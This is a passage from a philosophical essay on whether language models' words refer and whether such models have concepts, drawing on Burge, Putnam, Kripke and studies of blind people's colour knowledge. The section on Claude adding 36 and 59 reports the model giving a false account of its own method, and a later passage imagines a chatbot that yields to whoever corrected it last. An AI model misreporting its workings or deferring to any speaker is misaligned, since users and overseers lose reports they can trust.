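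Kripke's point about finite dispositions does not apply here either. The network has symbols for only 113 numbers, so a researcher can check all 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums.

His point about mistakes does apply. Like the networks described earlier that "grok" a task, this one began by memorising its examples. According to Nanda and colleagues, it then gradually built up the rotations, and later lost what it had memorised. For a while the two methods ran together, and leftovers from the first interfered with the second. The mechanism explains why the network gave each answer, but the resulting wrong answers count as errors in addition because the engineers wanted a network that adds. If they had wanted one that stored its examples, they could have said that the rotations were interfering with the memory.

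The same history partly answers Wittgenstein's doubts about looking inside a learner. Researchers could see the change happen, and the mechanism had started to form well before the network's answers to new sums suddenly improved. But even with everything in view, they would have no good reason to call any particular sum the first one the network really added.

Rotation is not what makes it addition either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that different training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. People also add in different ways, such as on their fingers or in columns. Two systems can follow the same rule by different procedures, so we cannot identify the rule just by finding the procedure.

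### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a similar study of its language model Claude. Asked for 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other worked out the last digit exactly, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that it had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the calculations.

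The explanation was false as a report of what happened inside the model, but that doesn't show that the model failed to understand "plus". A woman might add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, then write the sum out in columns if someone challenged her answer. The columns would show that her answer was right even if she hadn't used them to find it. If Wittgenstein was right that understanding is not an inner process, a system can understand addition and be wrong about how it adds. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its own workings.

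A model may also fail to follow a procedure it is given. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave several models an explicit rule for adding numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out each step. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it wrote out the steps correctly in only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers it got 39 sums right, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got none.

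Barman and colleagues conclude that these models have not fully mastered such rules. They argue that a system that had learned addition should get worse gradually as the numbers get longer, not collapse. The collapse is reasonable evidence about how the models arrive at their answers, but it can't show that they mean something other than addition by "plus", because people who mean addition also make mistakes with long numbers. A perfect score couldn't have proved that the models meant addition either, because, as Barman and colleagues point out, any test consists of finitely many cases, and theirs do too.

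They also contrast a speaker, whom other people continue to correct, with a model tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. The contrast is less sharp outside the laboratory, where people do correct a model's sums. The engineers who trained the modular network could say that 12 was the right answer to 68 + 57 because they had chosen the task. Claude learned the plus sign mostly from the writing of people who use it for ordinary addition, which is a reason to judge its answers by their rule. This will not satisfy a sceptic who doubts that those people follow any definite rule, but that doubt applies to them as much as to the model.

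## A patient who is wrong about arthritis: meaning fixed by other speakers

Someone who learns the plus sign from other people can be wrong about it by those people's standard. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that other people's use of a word helps determine both whether we apply it correctly and what we are thinking when we use it. His main example was a man who misunderstands the word "arthritis".

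The man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He knows it is in his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he believes the doctor and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

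Burge then imagined the same man living in a different community. His body, brain and experiences have been the same since birth, including the sounds he has heard and made. But doctors there use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatic complaints, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. When this man says that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, he is right.

Burge concluded that the first man has a false belief about arthritis and the second does not. He thought the second man probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all, since nobody in his community has a word for that particular illness. The second man's word "arthritis" expresses a different concept. The two men therefore think different thoughts because the people around them use the word differently, although nothing inside the men differs.

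### Elms, beeches and water

Burge's conclusion is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or community. Hilary Putnam had already argued for externalism about words in 1975. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and had much the same idea of both, a large deciduous tree. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have said something false. His word "beech" referred to beeches because of what philosophers call deference: he used the word with the meaning it had among other speakers, some of whom could tell the trees apart.

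Putnam's other example was Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An Earthling and his double on Twin Earth might have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids.

The missing part of meaning depends on experts for "beech" and on the liquid itself for "water". Even the experts of 1750 could have been wrong about that liquid, so "water" has a standard that does not reduce to what the community is inclined to say. "Plus" seemed to lack such a standard in Kripke's discussion of rules, though his sceptic would still ask why "water" meant H₂O and not "H₂O or XYZ". "Arthritis" is more like "beech", because nothing in nature forced doctors to group inflamed joints together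 and leave out aching thighs.

### Half-understood concepts

If Burge is right, people can have a concept that they understand incompletely. The patient is wrong about something that a dictionary would include in its definition of "arthritis", yet he has the concept ARTHRITIS. This is a problem for the view that having a concept requires making certain inferences. A man who thought that some bachelors were married might still have the concept BACHELOR, as long as he meant by the word what other people mean and would accept their correction.

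Burge thought that deference could make up for only some kinds of ignorance. If someone thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink, it would be misleading to report that he believed he had been drinking orangutans for breakfast. The patient is different because he knows a lot about arthritis and makes one mistake. Burge drew no exact line between the two cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

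A natural objection is that the patient only has a false belief about a word. He believes "arthritis" is the right name for what is wrong with his thigh. In the second community this belief is true, but only because people there use the word differently. On this view, the two men otherwise think alike.

Burge replied that the patient need not have been thinking about words. If someone asked why he believed that his arthritis had spread, he would describe the pain in his thigh. Because of this belief, he might take the pills that help his fingers, or expect the thigh to hurt more in the winter. A belief about the word would have these effects only if he also had beliefs about the illness it stands for. And his doctor could tell a French colleague what he believed, even if the colleague had never heard the English word. The patient probably does have a false belief about the word "arthritis",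 but he seems to have a false belief about arthritis as well.

When the doctor corrected him, the patient agreed that he had been wrong about his leg. If he had had a concept of his own, which covered thighs as well as joints, his belief would have been true and he would have had no reason to give way. A patient who insisted on his own usage might really have a different concept, so which concept a speaker has may depend largely on how he responds to correction.

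The two men in Burge's example may still share what Block called narrow meaning, which a psychologist might use to explain why they make the same complaint to the doctor and rub the same part of the leg. But narrow meaning cannot be what the patient and his doctor disagree about. Their disagreement requires a concept that the patient's inner states do not fix by themselves.

### A chatbot that accepts correction

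Like the patient, a chatbot uses words it got from other people for things it understands imperfectly. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that it could share our concepts for the same reason the patient does. He imagined a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them where to seek help. It has never had a rash or a headache. But if a thinker's concept can get its content from a public word, despite large gaps in the thinker's knowledge, the chatbot's lack of experience need not stop it from having the concept RASH.

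Butlin held that a system defers only if it is disposed to change its use of a word to match the experts'. Suppose the chatbot believes that any ink mark on the skin is a tattoo, and a user tells it that drawing on yourself with a marker pen doesn't count. If the chatbot then stops calling such marks tattoos, it is treating "tattoo" as a word whose meaning other people know better.

Fodor added that people often rely on one another to detect things, and he compared this to using a scientific instrument. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call, for example, may depend on a friend who says so whenever he hears one. Fodor's causal theory requires a reliable connection between curlews and the symbol CURLEW, and the friend can provide that connection. Similarly, a chatbot could have an inner state that occurs when users tell it they have headaches, and the users' reports would connect that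 state to headaches.

These arguments concern *which* concepts a chatbot has, on the assumption that it has some. Butlin argued separately that a chatbot could recombine its representations as the generality constraint requires, and that a medical chatbot would need to represent its users' bodies in order to do its job. (For the second reason, he denied that GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could have such concepts.)

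It is unclear whether today's chatbots defer in Butlin's sense. A model may accept a correction about tattoos, but its weights normally stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake in its next conversation. This alone does not seem to rule out deference, since a man with severe amnesia could defer to his doctor and need the same correction the next day. It matters more whom the model follows. If it would just as readily accept a user's claim that all tattoos wash off, it would be agreeing with whoever spoke last, whereas the patient with arthritis changed his mind because the person correcting him was a doctor.

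### Luke, Peano and the ants

Defenders of the robot reply to Searle wanted to give a computer its own contact with things, but externalism suggests that it might be able to rely on other people's contact with them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this idea for systems trained only on text. Their question is narrower than Butlin's. They ask whether the words a model produces refer to anything, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to things by using them.

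They begin with a picnic where some ants, by chance, leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

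According to Mandelkern and Linzen, "Peano" refers to Peano in Luke's message because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain this. He had never heard of Peano until he read one sentence, which made the same mistake as his message, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and it would be true.

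The same could hold for a model that learned the name from the same sentence. A common argument against models is that they receive only the forms of words, which don't determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that models receive words with histories. A speaker doesn't have to know a name's history for it to matter. Luke, for example, is wrong about the history of this one.

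Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, because they leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does. Models interact with people in linguistically ordinary ways, which counts in favour of membership. If membership requires drawing the right inferences from a word, such as "This is a tree" from "This is an elm", Mandelkern and Linzen see no special obstacle, since models learn the connections between words.

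They end with an imaginary man, Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. Eventually he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that he has joined our community and is talking about Peano. The example is good evidence that someone's words can refer to things he has been isolated from. It is weaker evidence that a model's words refer, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we naturally assume that he means something by what he writes.

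### Whether words need an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that this assumption is essential. In their view, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and models cannot have such intentions.

Their first example is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes the thing in the window is an animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what Sita said to be false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. They accept that if Sita were repeating someone else's remark without knowing which kind of bat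 it was about, the first speaker's intention would determine what "bat" meant, but they think such cases are rare.

They extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could have had any meaning, so a speaker has to intend to follow one of countless possible sets of conventions. The intention need not be conscious, and a child can have it without being able to describe it. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means the animal if the first concept leads her to speak.

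Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a model could do the same job. A model turns the string "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket, and its training teaches it only which pieces of text tend to follow which. If a model is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about whether "bat" refers to the animal or the cricket bat. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer and choose the interpretation that makes sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

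The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step in the model's processing because, as Millière and Buckner explain, later layers revise the list to suit the context. The model's internal state for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about flying mammals and one about cricket, and the difference can affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an inner representation and a speaker's behaviour, so the model seems to have something like what they ask for. They could reply that neither state represents a bat and that both merely reflect patterns in text. Their argument would then depend on the more general claim that nothing in a model represents things outside the text, and no longer on the ambiguity of "bat".

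Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, and tries to show that the names they produce refer anyway. The argument starts from Kripke's account of names, in which parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone who has never met the person and knows hardly anything about him. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

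Koch argues that the intention to follow earlier speakers matters when people first learn a name, because something has to connect their future use with other people's past use. After that, they use the name more or less automatically, without forming the intention each time, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. In Koch's view, a model doesn't need the intention to keep the reference the same, because its design makes the connection: engineers build models to use words as the texts they learn from use them.

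This reply seems right about the purpose of Kripke's requirement, but a model's design does not guarantee continuity. A user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark, and it will generally use the name that way. Koch could say that the user has then changed the reference, as the aardvark's owner did in Kripke's example, and that the old reference continues unless someone changes it.

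Shared names are a harder problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. When a model tells one of them his credit score, "Muhammad" should refer to him, even if most uses of the name in the training data referred to a famous boxer. Many chains of past usage lead to the name, and designing a model to follow past usage does not determine which chain it follows on a given occasion, so something about the particular conversation must. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, observes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and argues that an account of inherited reference must also explain how a model selects the right associations in context. Koch's argument therefore probably needs additional facts about what happens inside the model, even if those facts do not amount to an intention.

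Other philosophers reject Koch's argument. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can be true or false.

The philosopher Jessica Pepp drops Kripke's requirement in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, she points to children's use of names and to cases of involuntary reference, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on. A man who mutters his former wife's name in his sleep has named her, though he intended nothing. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself. Human speech has both kinds and model output has only the second, but she argues that this does not make the output's meaning an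 illusion.

Pepp's view makes reference very easy to achieve. A parrot that picked up "Napoleon" from its owner would presumably produce a word that refers to Napoleon. This is less absurd than it may sound, because the parrot need not know who Napoleon was, or even have said anything about him. Sita's case is also compatible with the view. Her intention settles which of two words she is using, but each word already had a meaning.

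### Libraries and photocopiers

The word "Shakespeare" in a printed biography refers to Shakespeare, although the printing press has no intentions. If a page of the book blew into a broken photocopier and was copied by accident, the copy would still be about Shakespeare. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses examples like these to develop a view called "bibliotechnism". It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which passes on what people have written. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If their words mean anything, the meaning is derivative, because it comes from the words of people who did have intentions.

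Unlike photocopiers, however, models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by considering simpler machines. One copies single words picked at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words together. Another machine replaces each name in a sentence with a name from elsewhere. If it turns the same sentence into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is new and false, but it means something, because the machine has copied the structure of the original sentence as well as the words.

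Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models pass on intelligibility, as well as grammar, from their training text to their output. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Copying grammar alone does not generally make text intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would very likely produce gibberish.

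Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights as one trained on ours. This is true, but it doesn't seem to refute externalism. The community's texts would mean something different from ours, but its members would understand them just as well as we understand ours. An externalist should therefore expect the two models to be like Burge's two patients, who are the same inside but whose words mean different things because other people use them differently.

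### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a more serious difficulty. In an early version of their paper, they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and died when the Terror's opponents turned on its leaders. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model could not have inherited its reference from other speakers. A model that drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts would be an even clearer case, because those parts would not have existed before the model drew them.

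Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways the reference could come from people. The people who rate a model's answers in training have intentions, but a model could presumably do the task without this stage of training. Its designers may intend its words to have meanings, but a team could have built the same model to measure the probability of sentences. The user may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever the description fits, but a random process might have produced the same request. Readers can work out who is meant, but they could do the same with a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand.

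The example of the accidental request is less convincing than the others. If nobody had asked for a disguised description of a real person, it would be unclear whether "Marion Starlight" named Robespierre or a character in a story. The actual case has a simpler explanation. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by describing something as well as by pointing to it. The user set up the game, and the model supplied a description using words that inherited their meanings from other texts. The new name could get its reference from those words.

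But this explanation works only if the description fits Robespierre. Suppose the model had mistakenly attached someone else's pamphlet to "Marion Starlight", but still answered questions about Starlight as it would answer questions about Robespierre. We would want to say that it was wrong about Robespierre, not that it was describing nobody, and it would then be natural to say that it had him in mind. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's suggestion that models might have a primitive ability of this kind, which does not require full beliefs or intentions.

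Lederman and Mahowald look instead to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simple, and it predicts how the model would answer further questions. In the early version, they concluded that such cases are evidence that models have intentions. In the published version, they say more cautiously that interpretationists may accept this conclusion, and stress that under interpretationism even very simple creatures can have beliefs. Someone who thinks an intention is a particular kind of inner state would want to look inside the model before agreeing.

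### Words that refer and speakers who understand

A word can refer to something even if whatever produced it lacks the corresponding concept. The photocopier's "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, though the photocopier has no concepts. Lederman and Mahowald accordingly say that meaningful text does not require understanding, and they are open to the idea that models have none. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Emma Borg also holds that a model's sentences have meaning through deference to the community, but that the model lacks what conscious understanding would require.

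Burge's argument concerns what someone thinks, but it starts from a man who already has beliefs, draws conclusions from them and worries about his leg. Deference explains why his concept is ARTHRITIS and not a private concept that also covers thighs, but not how he can have concepts at all. Putnam, too, expected speakers to know something about what they were talking about. A person who pointed to a snowball and asked whether it was a tiger would not have learned the word "tiger", even if he was willing to defer to zoologists.

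The history of a language model's words may therefore determine what "arthritis" refers to in its answers without determining whether the model has the concept. That depends on what the model can do with the word, such as inferring that someone with arthritis may have trouble opening jars, or working out why a pain in the thigh must have another cause. A model could do all of this even if it learned everything about pain from people who had felt it.

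## Speakers who have never seen colour: blind people and text-only models

People born blind learn about colour from people who have seen it. A woman born blind may know that blood is red, that red is more like orange than like blue, and that her red blouse clashes with her pink skirt. Someone talking to her on the phone would have no reason to doubt that she understands the word "red". But she cannot tell by looking whether anything is red, and she doesn't know what it is like to see it. If she has the concept RED anyway, a language model's lack of experience is not enough to show that it lacks the concept.

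### Locke's blind man and Geach's reply

In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke described a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that simple ideas such as scarlet come only from the senses, so no explanation in words could have helped the man. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, mention another of Locke's examples, in which a blind man who hears that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact while supposing that yellow is a texture.

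Few philosophers now accept Locke's general view that all concepts derive from experience. But according to Umeå University's *Thought and experience*, even his critics often accept a limited version, on which people can acquire a few concepts, such as RED and PAIN, only by having the corresponding experiences. Its defenders often discuss Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she learns everything books and lectures can teach about colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new, and one explanation is that she has acquired a concept she lacked.

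Geach, who took concepts to be abilities, attacked the empiricist theory even for RED, which looks like its best case. Nobody learns to use "red" just by looking at red patches, because using the word mostly means making judgements, often about things that are not in view. A person looking at a red patch also doesn't find two separate features in it, its redness and its being coloured, so picking out features of experience can't explain how she acquires two concepts, RED and COLOURED.

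Geach also thought the sensation of red could not be what the word means. Kenny (2015), in *Peter Thomas Geach*, explains that Geach took Wittgenstein to allow words a private reference but not a private sense. A sighted person can talk about their own sensation of red, but other people must also be able to grasp the sense of "red".

*Locke and the Meaning of Colour Words* (1975) agrees that having a concept is an ability, but holds that blind people have only part of it. They may know how colour words combine with other words, how colour resembles heat, and why colours matter in art. But they can't apply the words to their experience without relying on evidence. For example, a blind woman has to ask someone whether a tie is green, whereas a sighted woman can just see that it is.

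This describes the difference well, but it is less clear that the missing ability is essential to the concept. Perhaps there could be no concept RED unless somebody could see that things are red, but it doesn't follow that everybody who has the concept must be able to see this. Putnam, for example, had the concept BEECH and relied on other people to recognise beeches.

The philosopher Derek Ball made a similar point about Mary in 2009. Even before she leaves her room, Mary can share, through deference, the concept that other people express by "red". After leaving, she might say, "I always wondered what it was like to see red, and now I know." She could not have wondered about this without a concept of red. A defender of the limited view could reply that she wondered with one concept and found the answer with another, both called "red". But then what she found out would not quite be what she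 had wondered about. It seems better to say that she has the same concept as before and a new way of recognising and imagining red.

### What people born blind know about colour

In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor compared 16 people who had become blind early in life with 16 who had become blind later and with a sighted group. She asked them how alike the colours were in all 36 pairs of nine colour names. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, the groups had "extremely similar" ideas about which colours resembled which. Some of the early-blind participants said they had learned this from chance conversations about rubies and sunsets, or about how to dress to please sighted people.

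Later studies of the same kind disagreed about how well people born blind know the order of the colours. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind "See" Colour*, turned people's judgements of similarity into maps of colour names. The more alike people judged two colours to be, the closer together their names were placed. The maps of people born blind, like those of people who had lost their sight later, came close to the colour circle, on which red leads through yellow, green and blue back to red.

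Saysani also tested sighted people with severe red-green colour blindness. When they compared coloured cards, the difference between red and green disappeared from their maps, but it returned when the colours' names were printed on the cards. So words can supply some of the order of colours that a person's eyes do not.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people what colour various things were, and how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Answers to the second question are harder to memorise, so they help test the sceptical view that blind people have merely memorised remarks, such as that orange is a reddish yellow. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas,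 or two stop signs, were more likely to match than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, and a stop sign has to be easy to recognise, but a car works equally well in any colour.

Both groups also reasoned the same way about invented objects, which the blind participants could not have heard anyone describe. The science writer Emma Barratt concludes that the blind participants' understanding almost certainly comes from language, though not from memorised facts about particular things.

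These results are nearly the opposite of what Locke predicted. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that, according to an intuition going back to Locke, a blind person could learn arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding. In the experiment, the blind participants were worse than sighted participants at the arbitrary facts but about as good at explaining why things have the colours they do. If having a concept partly means knowing what follows from applying it, this is good evidence that the blind participants have colour concepts.

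The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza has compared blind people's knowledge of "red" to everyone's knowledge of "justice", since both come from hearing and reading about the concept. BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) describes a brain-imaging study by Caramazza, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues. Participants listened to abstract words, words such as "red" and "rainbow", and words for things that anyone can perceive, such as "cup". The results supported the idea that blind people's brains treat colour concepts more like abstract ones. Blind and sighted people could still have the same concepts, because two people can think about the same thing while their brains process it differently.

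### Pink flamingos

The largest differences appeared when Kim, Elli and Bedny asked about animals. Twenty people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, carried out a series of tasks, in one of which they sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles. They sorted them by shape, then by the texture of the skin, and then by colour. The researchers measured how closely the groups' sortings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

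| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Texture of the skin | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. A typical sighted participant's colour piles agreed with those of the other sighted people at 0.53, and a typical blind participant's at only 0.12.

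Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is pink. If blind people had learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it was the easiest of the three properties for sighted people to put into words. Sighted participants gave their colour piles similar labels, but described their shape piles in many different ways. The blind participants also seem to have tried to infer colour from the kind of animal, since their colour piles partly followed how closely the animals were related, while the sighted participants' piles did not.

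Blind people also make less use of the colours they do know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not rely on colour when grouping them.

Blind and sighted people show smaller differences in the associations they have with colours. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match musical tones to colour names. Blind people chose tones much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Locke's blind man was wrong to think that scarlet *is* like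 a trumpet, but sighted people have associations of this sort too.

None of these differences is a good reason to deny that blind people have colour concepts. A sighted child who has never heard of flamingos also lacks the belief that they are pink, but she may still have the concept PINK. The blind participants lacked many such beliefs, so their conceptions of colour (the information they associated with the concepts) contained less than sighted people's and had different gaps.

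### Learning a language from a dictionary

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language model without senses to a person born blind, since both have to learn about colours from words. But a blind person can feel the sun, smell a rose and bump into a table, whereas a model trained only on text encounters only text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained in 1990 why this difference might matter.

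Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up is defined in symbols she doesn't understand, and looking those up leads only to more symbols. She might eventually decipher them if she already spoke another language, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but she couldn't learn Chinese this way as her first language. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for, and he argued that it can't come entirely from other symbols.

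His solution required only some words to be connected directly with things, because other words could get their grounding from those. A girl who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, may recognise the first zebra she sees if someone has told her that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

A blind woman can learn "red" in roughly this way, by connecting the word with surfaces she has touched, with heat, and with people who can tell her things about an object across the room that she could not find out by touching it. This tells her what sort of property red is, although, unlike the girl with the zebra, she won't be able to recognise it. A model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from, so the evidence that blind people have colour concepts does not by itself show that such a model could have them.

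### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem for language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

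At first A notices nothing, because much of the conversation is small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it has noticed how B responds to good news, so it congratulates A on the invention. Finally an angry bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. Nothing like this has come up before, and the octopus has no useful advice to give.

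Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The octopus's reply about the catapult seems to make sense because A gives it a meaning.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models can do. Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its continuations were no help. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but they were trained on far more than one couple's messages, including accounts by people who have met bears. Their success does not refute the argument, since Bender and Koller would say that the reader supplies the meaning of the chatbot's advice, as with the octopus's messages. But if a good answer does not show that the octopus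 understands, its bad answer is little evidence that it doesn't. The argument then depends on whether text contains enough information about what words mean.

Xie and Alanwar describe two opposed answers, one of which is a mathematical result by Merrill and colleagues about a learner who sees only written assertions. If expressions always have the same value, as "seven" does, the learner can learn to imitate an understanding of the language. If an expression's value can change with context, as with "here" or "it", there may be no procedure that always succeeds. The result is about languages in general and does not show how much a learner could extract from ordinary English.

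Anders Søgaard argues the opposite, that what words refer to is probably learnable from text, because words occur together in patterns that are stable across languages and resemble patterns in other kinds of data, such as images. If a model's map of colour words has the same shape as the map of colours that people see, one could lay the first over the second to find which word goes with which colour.

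This works only if the shape is irregular. On an even circle, one could turn the map until "red" lay over green, and all the distances would still be right. Colours are less evenly arranged (a vivid yellow is lighter than a vivid blue, for example), so there may be only one good fit. But laying one map over the other requires having both, and the octopus has only the words. Søgaard's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that text contains information about reference than to the claim that a text-only system has connected words to the things they refer to. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea asks whether a model that has learned how colours resemble one another might even have something like a sensory representation of them, but leaves the question open.

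### What a next-word predictor is for

Butlin thought that a medical chatbot could have the concept RASH but that GPT-3 could not. He relied on a theory that what an inner state represents depends on its function, and did not appeal to any lack of experience.

A petrol gauge illustrates the theory. As the tank empties, the needle falls and the car gets lighter, so the needle's position is correlated with the car's weight as well as with the amount of petrol. But the gauge represents the petrol, because its function is to show the driver how much is left. Because it has that function, a needle stuck at "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, rather than merely stuck.

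The same reasoning applies to a state inside a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's task is to give patients suitable advice, and it does this better if one of its inner states occurs only when a patient has a red patch of skin, and always then. If the chatbot's designers or its training kept the state *because* it helped in this way, the state's function is to indicate red skin. The state is then incorrect if it occurs in a conversation with a patient who only has a bruise, even if nobody notices.

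GPT-3, by contrast, only had to continue text, and a continuation succeeded if it was likely, whether or not it was true. Butlin concluded that GPT-3's states needed to represent only words and their patterns, so it could represent the word "red" but not the colour. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test, but it could say that Richard I was king of England before John without representing either king. It only had to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin expected it to repeat common misconceptions for the same reason.

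People could use GPT-3 to find things out, but Butlin did not think this gave its states a new function. Someone can open a tin of paint with a screwdriver, but that is not its function, because nobody shaped it for that purpose.

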